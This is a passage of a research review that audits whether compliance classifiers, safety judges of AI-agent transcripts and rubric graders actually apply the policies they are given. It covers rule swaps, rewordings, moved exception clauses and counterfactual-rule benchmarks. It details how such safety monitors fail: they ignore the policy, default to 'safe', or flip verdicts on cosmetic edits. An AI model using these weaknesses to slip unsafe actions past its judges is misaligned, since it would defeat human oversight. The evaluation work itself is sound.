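A fair audit would concentrate on *rule-necessary* cases, which nobody can decide correctly from the facts alone. Sadhu and colleagues approximate this set for each model by selecting the cases it judged correctly with the rule and incorrectly after the rule was deleted. Swapping the rule flipped 73% to 100% of verdicts on these cases, compared with 1.5% to 12% in the full sample. They conclude that models follow the rule closely in cases that depend on it.

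| Model | Selected cases | Flipped by swap | Expected by chance | Selected cases with a negation | Flipped by negation | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 132 | 78.0% | 66.9% | 42 | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 187 | 73.3% | 72.3% | 53 | 37.7% | 47.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 120 | 75.0% | 66.5% | 36 | 38.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 74.5% | 69.5% | 31 | 51.6% | 55.2% |
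| Llama Guard 3 | 49 | 100% | 100% | 23 | 17.4% | 17.4% |

Much of this rise follows from how the cases were selected. In every selected case, deleting the rule changes the verdict. Because only two verdicts are possible, swapping the rule flips the verdict exactly when it produces the same verdict as deleting the rule. The 73% to 78% for the general-purpose models is therefore the share of selected cases in which an irrelevant rule and no rule led to the same verdict. A high share is unsurprising, because an irrelevant rule, much like an empty field, gives a model nothing to apply.

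The control is so easy to pass that Llama Guard 3, the least sensitive model in the audit, got the highest score on it. The classifier had labeled a few dozen cases non-compliant, and the 49 selected cases must come from among them. It answers "compliant" after almost any edit, so all 49 verdicts flipped.

The chance rates in the table support the same conclusion. They come from applying the formula in the previous section to the selected cases. Because of the selection, the original verdicts lean towards one answer and the swapped verdicts towards the other, so about 70% would differ even if the two sets were paired at random. After correction for multiple tests, only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded its chance rate. Mistral-7B narrowly missed the threshold.

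Negation is a better test on these cases because the negated rule still concerns the right subject. It flipped a third to a half of the general-purpose models' verdicts, no more than chance would produce. With 31 to 53 cases per model, the samples are too small to show much, but they don't support the conclusion that the models follow what the rule requires. The remaining evidence is the deletion result used to select the cases. Deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in 94 to 187 cases per general-purpose model, or 2% to 5% of the total, and some of those changes may be jitter.

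Only six cases met the criterion for all four general-purpose models, which suggests that meeting it depends more on the model than on the case. Annotators could instead decide, without looking at any model's output, which cases are impossible to judge without the rule. It would take less work to delete the rule in several runs, use some of those runs to select cases, and measure flips in the others. This would at least remove the part of the effect that comes from chance in a single run.

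### Tax law, privacy policies and contracts

The same edits changed 8.1% of Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts on the original cases, but 25.5% on 887 items from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. They changed 31.8% on ContractNLI, where the task is to decide whether a contract supports or contradicts a given statement.

The LegalBench figure is hard to interpret because the model answered 49.7% of the items correctly, no better than guessing. The items ask whether a tax provision leads to a stated result, or whether a privacy policy supports a stated claim. A model that cannot do this task may change its answer because the prompt looks different, without having used the rule's content before or after the change. Sadhu and colleagues attribute part of the higher rate to the task's difficulty.

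ContractNLI is a clearer test, since the model got 78.6% right. The "rule" is the statement and the "case" is an excerpt from the contract. Half of the 400 sampled statements follow from their contract and half contradict it, and a model cannot tell which from the excerpt alone. Any model that reads the statement would therefore be expected to show higher sensitivity. The comparison supports the view that the cases are a large part of why the rates on OmniCompliance-100K are low. The other four models were not run on ContractNLI, so their behavior there is unknown.

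### Classifiers that accept a custom policy

The general-purpose models in these audits were not trained as compliance checkers. Several developers have trained classifiers specifically to apply a policy the user writes, but have mostly tested them for accuracy.

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, trained such classifiers on conversations paired with some 40,000 policies. They also wrote DynaBench, a test set of 543 examples whose rules do not appear in the training data. DynaGuard-8B reached an F1 score of 73.1% on this test, compared with 13.1% for Llama Guard 3. F1 combines the share of a classifier's flagged conversations that are violations with the share of violations that it flags. Some test policies explicitly allow content that a safety classifier might flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting, and these come closest to testing prior override. But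 Hoover and colleagues built the test set by writing a policy and then one conversation that complied with it and one that did not, which makes DynaBench an ordinary accuracy test, not a sensitivity check.

The published results for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's classifier for custom policies, are of the same type. TechInformed reports that the classifier was more accurate than OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking model in an internal evaluation with multiple policies. That score shows that the model relies on the stated rules only if the same content must receive different labels under different policies. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives safety metrics for chat, which is not the models' intended use.

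*LPG* tests rule dependence on DynaGuard-8B and the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B. For each unsafe example, the researchers removed only the policy items it violated. This edit is more informative than deleting the whole list because it has a required verdict, which is "safe" if no remaining item prohibits the content. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%, although training on custom policies had made it the more accurate classifier.

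These rates depend partly on how readily a model answers "safe". If they include examples that the model already called safe under the full policy, a model that called everything safe would score 100%. Qwen3-4B's F1 score with the full policy was 26.9%, so it missed many violations, and its 64% may partly reflect a tendency to answer "safe". DynaGuard-8B's low rate is harder to dismiss, because in most of these examples it kept flagging content that no remaining rule prohibited.

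Deleting the whole list had a much larger effect here than in the audit of regulatory cases. Accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points, and F1 dropped below 6% as the models defaulted to "safe". An empty list of prohibitions naturally means that nothing is prohibited, but a question about compliance with a missing rule has no natural interpretation. Flip rates after deletion are therefore not comparable between the two formats.

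The LPG researchers built their own classifier to fix this weakness, but they did not report its removal test results separately. They expanded a version of DynaBench with examples whose violated items had been removed, and gave LPG's accuracy on the whole set, which was 72.2%, slightly above DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%.

### Two rules crossed with two cases

The detector audit provides the missing test of LPG, along with a benchmark whose answers cannot be guessed from the scenario's wording alone. An earlier version of the benchmark paired each scenario with one permissive rule and one prohibitive rule, so a detector could pass by recognising which rule sounded stricter, without reading the scenario. The improved version pairs each of two rules with each of two scenarios. In one example, a bank applies simplified checks to a dormant account with a balance of $2,500, and the rule sets a different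 maximum balance for each type of account.

| Scenario | Limits: retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | Limits: retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail account, $2,500 | violation | compliant |
| Institutional account, $2,500 | compliant | violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each label, so neither alone predicts the answer, and the word-counting program scores exactly 0.5. The benchmark has 200 such groups of four from eight domains, and a model gets credit for a group only if all four verdicts are correct. Random guessing would succeed in 6.25% of groups. A model that responds only to the type of account, or only to the rule, gets two verdicts right in every group and so gets no credit.

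Llama-3.1-8B solved none of the groups when it had to answer immediately. When it reasoned step by step first, it solved 74.4% of a sample of 40 groups (95% confidence interval 58.9% to 85.4%). The size of the gain is uncertain because the test used one prompt and one random seed, and the reasoning version also had more computation available. The gain still limits what the first audit, *Verdict Without the Rule*, can show about current systems. That audit tested the same model, also with one-word answers, and none of its five models was a frontier model. Its flip rates may be much too low for a stronger model that reasons before it decides.

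LPG solved 1% of the groups. The researchers then took the 200 violating cases, placed each case's violated rule in a list with four irrelevant rules, and edited the list in several ways. LPG flagged 182 of the cases (91%) under the full list. Removing the violated rule changed the verdict to "safe" in 44.5% of these 182 cases, and replacing it with the version that permits the conduct did so in 7.1%. The 7.1% is no evidence that LPG is sensitive to the replacement, because verdicts unrelated to the edit would come out "safe" about 9% of the time.

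Yet LPG gave the violated rule's correct position in the list 91% to 95% of the time. It could find the relevant rule, but its verdict hardly depended on the limits in that rule, so a correct citation is not proof that LPG applied the rule. This result is specific to rules with two limits that depend on a category. A classifier that cannot compare numbers would fail this test even if it used simpler prohibitions correctly.

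More policy text can also harm a classifier simply by taking up input space. In Sadhu and colleagues' detector audit, LPG ranked DynaBench conversations better with no policy (an AUROC of 0.913) than with the correct policy (0.681) or an unrelated one (0.687). They attribute this mainly to LPG's input limit of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments). A long policy pushes part of the conversation out of the input, and on this test set the conversation alone largely predicts the label.

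The crossed benchmark tests both whether answers depend on the rule and whether they are correct, because arithmetic determines all four answers in a group. Substituting an unrelated rule tests only dependence. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian benchmark based on professional codes of ethics, checks the two separately for the model that grades its answers. It gave the grader a clause from elsewhere to check that the verdicts depend on the norm supplied, and compared the verdicts with human labels to check that the grader applies the norm correctly.

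LPG's training data may explain part of its result. Its developers varied the list of policies between examples, but whenever an example was unsafe, the list included the rule it violated. The classifier could therefore learn to recognise unsafe content and find the matching rule without learning that the same content becomes acceptable when the rule changes. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier of text and images whose developers present the same content under several policies and recompute the label each time, so a classifier that ignores the policy gets some of the training examples wrong.

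## Audits that shift the threshold or only reword the policy

A model that ignores its policy passes every invariance test, since rewording a text it doesn't use cannot change its verdicts. Llama Guard 3, which called nearly every regulatory case compliant, would probably do very well on these tests. A model that changes its verdict after any edit fails invariance tests but can pass many sensitivity tests. A tester who runs only one kind of test may therefore approve a useless model.

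*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* applies both tests to models that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely. The rule is the policy, and the case is a transcript of the agent's work.

### Transcripts, judges and edits

The researchers drew 300 transcripts from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge, both public test sets. Their basic policy lists six grounds for an "unsafe" verdict, including fraud, sharing user data beyond what the user authorized, and taking a consequential step that the user did not verify.

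GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 200 each, and Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, of which 245 gave usable results. These four are inexpensive models of the kind that automated pipelines use. The researchers also tested a much more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 200 transcripts.

Another model, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, rewrote the policy for each transcript. The examples below concern a ban on sharing private information without verified authorization.

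| Edit | Example | Should verdicts change? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Active voice becomes passive | No |
| Synonyms | "must not" becomes "is prohibited from" | No |
| Exception moved | The permitted case comes first and the violation second | No |
| Weaker obligation | "must not" becomes "should avoid" | Possibly |
| Reversed framing | Safe conduct comes first and unsafe conduct second | Possibly, in borderline cases |
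| Irrelevant metadata | A version number and a review date | No |
| Strict policy replaced by lenient | "any violation" becomes "clear and significant violations" | Yes, from unsafe to safe |

The three annotators unanimously accepted 97% of the rewrites in the first three rows as equivalent, and the researchers regenerated the others until they passed. But the annotators' standard may have been too loose. The paper's example of a synonym edit also replaces "private information" with "confidential data" and "verified authorization" with "confirmed consent". A court order can authorize a disclosure that nobody consented to, so a different verdict after this edit may be justified.

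The strict and lenient policies differ in more than a threshold. The strict one tells the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Under the strict clause on user data, any sharing is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorized that exact recipient. Under the lenient clause, sharing is unsafe if the agent has strong evidence of serious harm or that the user had not approved the recipient. Because the strict clause doesn't mention harm, a harmful disclosure to an authorized recipient could in principle be safe under the strict policy but unsafe under the lenient one.

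### Results

The first column of figures shows jitter, and the next four show excess flip rates, with jitter already subtracted. The last column is not corrected for jitter and covers 200 ASSEBench transcripts per judge.

| Judge | Jitter | Syntax | Synonyms | Exception moved | All equivalent rewrites | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
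| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one flipped 516 verdicts across the five judges, all but one from unsafe to safe, so the verdicts do depend on the policy.

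Moving the exception clause had the largest effect of any equivalent rewrite on Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper's summary gives DeepSeek's 9.1% as the maximum, but its results include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash after changes in syntax. When the researchers collected new verdicts later, Gemini's figure fell to 2.1%, while DeepSeek's figure for moved exceptions was 9.5%. DeepSeek also changed 7.2% of its verdicts above jitter when the researchers moved exceptions in a second policy, and 4.1% on transcripts from a third test set. Its sensitivity to where an exception appears is therefore better established than any other rewrite effect.

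One of DeepSeek's flips involved an agent that republished copyrighted material from a public health website. Both human labels were "safe", and DeepSeek gave the same label in all three runs under the basic policy. When the exception was moved, it labeled the transcript "unsafe" and cited the ban on sharing private information without authorization, although the material was public.

Sensitivity to wording also depends on the starting policy, so a good result on one policy is weak evidence that a judge will do well on another. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess flip rate of the four smaller judges under the basic policy but the highest, 6.1%, under the second.

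### Whether real and cosmetic changes had comparable effects

The paper's own figures contradict its conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes in the policy "with comparable strength". With jitter subtracted from both, the strict-to-lenient switch flipped about 4.5 times as many verdicts as the average equivalent rewrite for Gemini 3 Flash, 9 times as many for Claude Haiku 4.5, 19 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 50 for GPT-5.4-mini. Even for each judge's worst equivalent rewrite, the ratio is at least 3. For GPT-5.6 Sol, equivalent rewrites caused no flips beyond jitter.

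The claim is more plausible for small changes in meaning. Replacing "must not" with "should avoid" flipped 4.9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts above jitter, close to its 3.6% for equivalent rewrites. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the same replacement flipped fewer verdicts than identical reruns did. Flipping so few verdicts isn't necessarily a fault, because the annotators found that 30% of the rewrites meant to change the policy slightly had changed none of the six properties, and nobody determined how many verdicts the others should have changed.

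Adding metadata such as version numbers flipped 10.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and 5.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, but these are raw rates, and DeepSeek's equals its jitter. The direction of the flips is more informative than their rate, because most went from safe to unsafe for all four smaller judges.

### How many verdicts should have flipped

The researchers require a good judge's verdicts to flip in proportion to the change in threshold, but they never measure the size of that change. They report how many verdicts flipped and the directional ratio. However, a judge can have a perfect ratio and still flip the wrong verdicts.

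ASSEBench offers a partial answer, because each transcript has one human label under a strict standard and another under a lenient one. The researchers call a transcript clear if the two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. If these labels are taken as the correct verdicts, a judge should flip on every ambiguous transcript and on no clear one. The published percentages imply that the 200 transcripts in the strict-to-lenient test comprised 50 ambiguous and 150 clear ones, and that the smaller judges flipped as follows:

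| Judge | Flips on the 50 ambiguous transcripts | Flips on the 150 clear transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35 (70%) | 88 (59%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 (34%) | 47 (31%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 (78%) | 102 (68%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 (50%) | 45 (30%) |

The judges did badly by this standard. Between 64% and 73% of each judge's flips were on clear transcripts, which make up 75% of the sample, so the flips were almost unrelated to whether the human labels agreed. Only Gemini 3 Flash flipped on ambiguous transcripts more often than chance would easily explain. When a judge flips on a clear transcript, one of its two verdicts contradicts both human labels. None of this is visible in the directional ratios, which are near-perfect.

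However, the number of required flips is unknown, because people assigned the labels under ASSEBench's own strict and lenient standards, while the judges used policies that the researchers wrote later. If the new lenient policy excuses more than ASSEBench's lenient standard does, many flips on clear transcripts would be correct. To count the required flips, annotators would have to label each transcript under both of the judges' policies.

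### Flips classed as unreasonable

The researchers also count flips on clear transcripts after equivalent rewrites, and they call these flips unreasonable. Unreasonable flips made up 18% of all flips from the rewrites for GPT-5.4-mini, 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 43% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 29% for Gemini 3 Flash and 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This share includes jitter, meaning verdicts that change between identical runs. Jitter could account for all of GPT-5.6 Sol's flips, since its verdicts changed in about 5.5% of comparisons after equivalent rewrites and in 6.3% of comparisons between identical runs.

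The study's design lets us calculate the unreasonable share that jitter alone would produce. In this part of the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 100 clear and 50 ambiguous ASSEBench transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same configuration. Three of the five types of rewrite were equivalent. If random flips were equally common on clear and ambiguous transcripts, the unreasonable share would be 2/3 × 3/5, or 40%. If they were twice as common on ambiguous transcripts, it would be 1/2 × 3/5, or 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of 31% is therefore about what a judge would get if wording didn't affect it but it was less consistent on borderline cases.

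GPT-5.4-mini judged equal numbers of clear and ambiguous transcripts, so the first calculation gives 30% for that judge. Part of its better result comes from the sample it judged.

The excess flip rate on clear transcripts is a fairer measure, and the paper also reports it for the smaller judges. Excluding replies that could not be parsed, it was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. All four rates are statistically above zero. These judges change some clear verdicts because of wording, but far fewer than readers might infer from a share of 18% to 43%.

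The jitter correction may remove too much. The paper defines an "anchor" verdict for each transcript, which is the majority verdict of the three identical runs. If the researchers compared each rewrite with the anchor, random flips would be rarer than between two single runs. For example, if a judge answers "unsafe" on a transcript 10% of the time, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with a majority of three only about 12% of the time. If the comparison did use the anchor, GPT-5.6 Sol's true excess could be as high as about 2 percentage points, which is still small.

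### The Policy Invariance Score

The paper combines its measures into a Policy Invariance Score between 0 and 1:

PIS = max(0, 1 − S × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U])

E is the excess flip rate after equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to zero. D is the directional ratio, U is the unreasonable share, and S is a scaling constant that the researchers set to 5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, E is 0, D is 1 and U is 0.31:

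PIS = 1 − 5 × (0 + 0 + 0.3 × 0.31) = 1 − 0.465 ≈ 0.54

The paper labels scores from 0.4 to 0.6 "fragile". GPT-5.6 Sol has the best possible values on E and D, so it loses points only on U, and jitter may explain that entire loss. If correcting U for jitter brought it to zero, the same verdicts would earn a score of 1. GPT-5.4-mini does slightly worse on E and D but scores 0.70.

The share of unreasonable flips also accounts for most of the deduction in the other scores. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the weighted terms are 0.014 for excess flips (E), 0 for direction and 0.129 for unreasonable flips (U), so U contributes 90% of the deduction. U has this much effect despite nominal weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 because it is a percentage of flips, while E is a percentage of all comparisons and stays in single digits. A judge that flipped only once, on a clear transcript after an equivalent rewrite, would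 have a U of 100% and a score of zero.

The label depends on the scaling constant, S. With S at 1, GPT-5.6 Sol would score 0.91, and with S at 2 it would score 0.81, both "robust" on the paper's scale. At 3 it would score 0.72, or "moderate". The researchers chose 5 so that the worst result in their sample would come out near zero, so a judge's label depends on how badly the worst judge did. S doesn't affect the ranking, as they point out, and they tested the ranking of the four smaller judges under 2,000 random sets of weights. GPT-5.4-mini came first in nearly all of them, but changing the weights can't remove the jitter included in the measure.

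The scores also changed over time. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48 in the later collection under the same three-run protocol, and its label changed from "unreliable" to "fragile". The paper recommends publishing the separate measures alongside the score, and those measures are much more useful than the score.

### Other tests that change a grading rubric

Researchers have made similar edits to rubrics, the written criteria a model uses to grade answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed one criterion at a time without changing the answer. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether each reply to a medical question from the test set HealthBench met the criterion. Its verdict reversed in 16.8% of 1,000 pairs with answers from the model Gemma and in 32.2% with answers from Llama.

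The rates were low because the judge kept answering "not satisfied". For Gemma's answers, it gave that verdict on both the criterion and its opposite in 82.4% of pairs. Applying the chance formula for biased judges to the published counts gives 17.0% for Gemma and 32.7% for Llama, almost exactly the observed rates. The verdicts under the reversed criterion therefore had no detectable connection with those under the original.

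Rejecting both criteria isn't always a mistake, though. If a criterion requires the answer to recommend a certain drug and its reversal requires the answer to advise against it, an answer that doesn't mention the drug meets neither. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but assumed that every verdict should reverse. They report using a temperature of 1 for all model queries, so jitter was probably high. They tested only one small judge, which did poorly even on ordinary grading. Given one answer written to satisfy a criterion and another written to violate it, the judge told them apart correctly in 37.7% of pairs and got them the wrong way round in 17.8%.

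*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about rubrics' influence. It separates the effects of four factors on a judge's strictness, and finds that the rubric's content has a larger effect than its presentation, the rule for combining answers to individual questions, or the choice of judge model. This is consistent with the reversal test, because changing a rubric can make a judge stricter on average without changing the individual verdicts that should change.

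*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria it assesses at the same time, even though the answer stays the same. If a tester edits one item of a long rubric, flips on the unedited items therefore count as forbidden.

*FlexGuard* (2026) tests content moderation classifiers under three standards that differ in strictness. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, did best on users' prompts under the strict standard, but its F1 score dropped by 19.2% under the loose one. The gap between GPT-5's best and worst results was more than 8%. For the open-source classifiers that return only "safe" or "unsafe", the researchers adjusted a numerical cut-off outside the model for each standard. Those results therefore show how well the model's risk estimates suit each standard, but are weak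 evidence of whether it can apply a written one.

F1 can also fall just because a looser standard leaves fewer violations to find. A classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of other content has an F1 of 0.90 if half of the content violates the standard. If only a fifth does, its F1 is 0.78, even though its error rates are the same. Comparisons of F1 between levels of strictness therefore need to correct for the share of content that violates each standard, just as comparisons of flip rates need to correct for answer bias.

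### Whether studies of rewording overstate instability

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the way researchers score answers. They gave seven models questions from six test sets, putting each question in 12 differently worded templates. For multiple-choice questions, a common scoring method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. For open questions, a program looks for an answer in a fixed form. Both methods can mark a correct answer wrong because the model expressed it differently.

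With conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model read the full replies and compared them with the correct answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings from different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the conventional scoring program already recognized equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

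The objection applies to some figures in the policy-invariance study. After equivalent rewrites, Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed output in 153 of 735 comparisons. Counting these as flips raises its excess flip rate from 7.6% to 26.6% and lowers its score from 0.41 to 0.03. Malformed output is a practical problem, but it is not evidence that the judge understood the policy differently. The researchers cite Hua and colleagues and report the results with and without these failures counted as flips. The other three smaller judges had no such failures, so scoring errors of this kind cannot explain their flips.

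*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) still describes language models as extremely sensitive to small wording changes that preserve meaning, and offers a mathematical account of why. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, if about as many become wrong as become right. These changes hardly matter for ranking models, but they do matter to an applicant who loses an approval because an exception clause was moved, even if another applicant's refusal becomes an approval.

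In the human checks by Hua and colleagues, annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each test set under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the result. If just one of the 12 differed each time, two randomly chosen templates would disagree on 4.5% of all questions, and if the templates split evenly, they would disagree on 14.7%. The safety judges' raw flip rates after equivalent rewrites are similar, mostly between 4% and 9%. However, Hua and colleagues did not rerun identical prompts to measure random variation, and some of their templates changed more than the wording.

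## Experiments with rules that contradict training

A rule that contradicts a model's training makes an informative test because a model that ignores the rule usually makes a predictable mistake. In such tests, researchers have redefined π, swapped the meanings of plus and minus, and changed what happens when one chess piece captures another.

These priors are much stronger than a memory of last year's income limit. The plus sign probably appears many millions of times in a model's training text, and the figure $2,888 far less often. The experiments show how a model can fail to override its priors, but their failure rates are a poor estimate of how often a model would ignore a new income limit.

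### Early tests

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In Redefine, one of the 11 winning tasks, the prompt gives a common symbol or word a new meaning, and the model must answer a simple question about it. In one example, the prompt redefines π as 462, and the model must choose 4 or 3 as the first digit of π. The task has 1,244 items, and human checkers agreed with the intended answer on every item they sampled.

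In every series of models, the largest scored lower than the smallest. The smallest always scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but in more than half the series the largest scored 50% or lower. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the usual meaning more firmly and rely on it more heavily when the prompt contradicts it.

The smaller models' better scores don't prove that they applied the redefinition. The number 462 appears in the prompt just before the question, so a model that tends to repeat recent text will choose 4 without using the new definition of π. Larger models may score lower partly because they have less of this tendency.

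Most of the models in the contest had not been trained to follow instructions, but on a related task such training made performance worse. In that task, a model must repeat a sentence that contains a small error, such as a misspelling. Larger models corrected the error more often, and performance fell more steeply with size in two series whose developers had trained them further on human ratings. On some tasks the trend reversed in the largest models, so these results are weak evidence of how later models behave.

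*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu et al., 2024) compared 11 familiar tasks with versions that changed one of the usual assumptions. The models retained some ability on the changed versions but did consistently worse than on the originals.

The mix of cases in the chess task from *Reasoning or Reciting?* can show why a model makes errors. The model decides whether a four-move opening is legal when knights and bishops have swapped starting positions. Of the 400 openings, 200 are legal only in ordinary chess and 200 are legal only after the swap. A model that ignores the swap gets all 400 wrong, while one that guesses gets about 200 right. A score far below 50% therefore suggests that the model is relying on the ordinary rules it learned in training, and a score near 50% suggests confusion.

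The researchers also ask the model where each of the eight knights and bishops starts. If it places them correctly but still judges openings by the ordinary rules, it has read the new rule without applying it. Accuracy on the openings alone would not distinguish this failure from misreading the rule.

In later tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy under rules that contradicted the facts ranged from under 6% to 97%, depending on the test set and the number of rules in the prompt.

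### Separating conflict from unfamiliarity

A model that fails on a redefined symbol may be falling back on the old meaning, or it may have trouble applying any unfamiliar rule. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, designed the benchmark PLSemanticsBench to separate these explanations. They give a model a program in a small language similar to C, along with a complete set of formal rules for that language, and ask for the final value of every variable. The answer counts as correct only if all the values are right.

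The benchmark has three versions of each program. In the swapped version, plus and minus exchange meanings, as do multiplication and division, "less than" and "greater than", "equal" and "not equal", and "and" and "or". In the new-symbol version, letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace all the operators, along with keywords such as "while". The prompt's worked example adds 10 and 23, and in the three versions it would look roughly like this, with ◇ standing in for the unfamiliar letter:

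| Version | Expression in the program | Correct result | Result from the familiar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 + 23 | 33 | 33 |
| Swapped | 10 − 23 | 33 | −13 |
| New symbols | 10 ◇ 23 | 33 | none |

Judging by the prompt template, the researchers change the symbols in the program and the rules together, so the underlying computation is the same each time. The only difference is how much the model's prior helps or hinders it.

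In the standard version, a model can answer correctly from its training alone. GPT-5-mini got every short program right without any rules in the prompt, so its 99% score with the rules is not evidence that it used them. With new symbols, a model needs the rules because the symbols have no familiar meaning. With swapped symbols, it also has to override a familiar meaning that gives a different answer.

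Subtracting the scores separates the two difficulties. The drop from standard to new symbols measures the cost of working from unfamiliar rules. Any further drop from new symbols to swapped symbols measures the cost of the conflict. These are the results for the short programs, which people had adapted from existing solutions to coding problems, with rules in a notation called K:

| Model | Standard | New symbols | Swapped | Cost of unfamiliarity (points) | Further cost of conflict (points) |
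|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, answering directly | 26% | 8% | 6% | 18 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 78% | 38% | 2% | 40 | 36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, step by step | 75% | 56% | 3% | 19 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-32B | 93% | 72% | 21% | 21 | 51 |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 82% | 71% | 16 | 11 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% | 16 | 43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% | 5 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% | 6 | −3 |

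Swapped symbols were much harder than new ones for most of these models, which is good evidence that the familiar meanings interfered. If unfamiliar rules were the only problem, swapped symbols would be no harder. They should even be easier, because the keywords keep their usual form and the program takes up less of the input, so the last column probably understates the interference.

This comparison works only if a model is fairly good at the task. When GPT-4o-mini answered directly, it failed so often with new symbols that a conflict with familiar meanings could hardly lower its score. The 2-point drop therefore doesn't mean that it can disregard those meanings.

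The size of GPT-4o-mini's gap is also uncertain. The table gives its step-by-step accuracy with new symbols as 38%, but an appendix gives 18%. The lower figure would shrink the gap from 36 points to 16 but not change its direction.

That appendix also tests whether new symbols are difficult because a rare letter can take up several tokens. When the researchers replaced the rare letters with single-token symbols, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 17%, about the same as before. Splitting the letters into several tokens was therefore not the main problem.

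Difficulty reading the notation does not explain why most models failed. In a preliminary test, the researchers showed them a formal rule and asked them to choose the right description from five, or showed them a description and asked them to choose the right rule. Most models had near-perfect scores in all three versions. They could usually identify what a swapped rule meant on its own, but gave wrong final values when they had to use such rules in a program.

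Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 97% is the best evidence in this study that a model can override a very strong prior. It could not have reached that score by using the familiar meanings, because models that seemed to rely on them got only about 2% of the programs right. GPT-5-mini must also have used the new meanings often to score 79%.

### Whether wrong answers match the familiar meaning

A model can score low even if it applies the new meanings most of the time. Suppose a program uses swapped operators ten times, and one mistake is enough to make the final values wrong. A model that applied the new meaning correctly two times out of three would get about 2% of such programs right (2/3 to the tenth power is 0.017). GPT-4o-mini's 2% score is therefore compatible with partial use of the rules, and does not by itself show that the model used the old meanings throughout.

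A tester could distinguish these cases by running each program again with the familiar meanings and comparing the results with the model's wrong answers. Exact matches would be strong evidence that the model ignored the swap. Answers that match neither run would suggest that it applied the new meanings in only some places.

Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with new symbols from 8% to 38%, but lowered its accuracy with swapped symbols from 6% to 2%. This is indirect evidence that the model was applying the swapped symbols' familiar meanings, because applying them more carefully would produce the wrong answer more reliably. If the swapped rules had merely confused the model, the reasoning that clearly helped it work through unfamiliar rules should have helped here too.

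A follow-up study, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to examining the wrong answers. The model only has to decide whether a program runs successfully or stops with an error and, if it stops, which rule it violates. The researchers made five faulty copies of each of 491 valid programs, for a total of 2,946 programs including the originals. The five faults are a "break" outside a loop, a "continue" outside a loop, division by zero, taking a remainder with a divisor of zero, and use of an undeclared variable.

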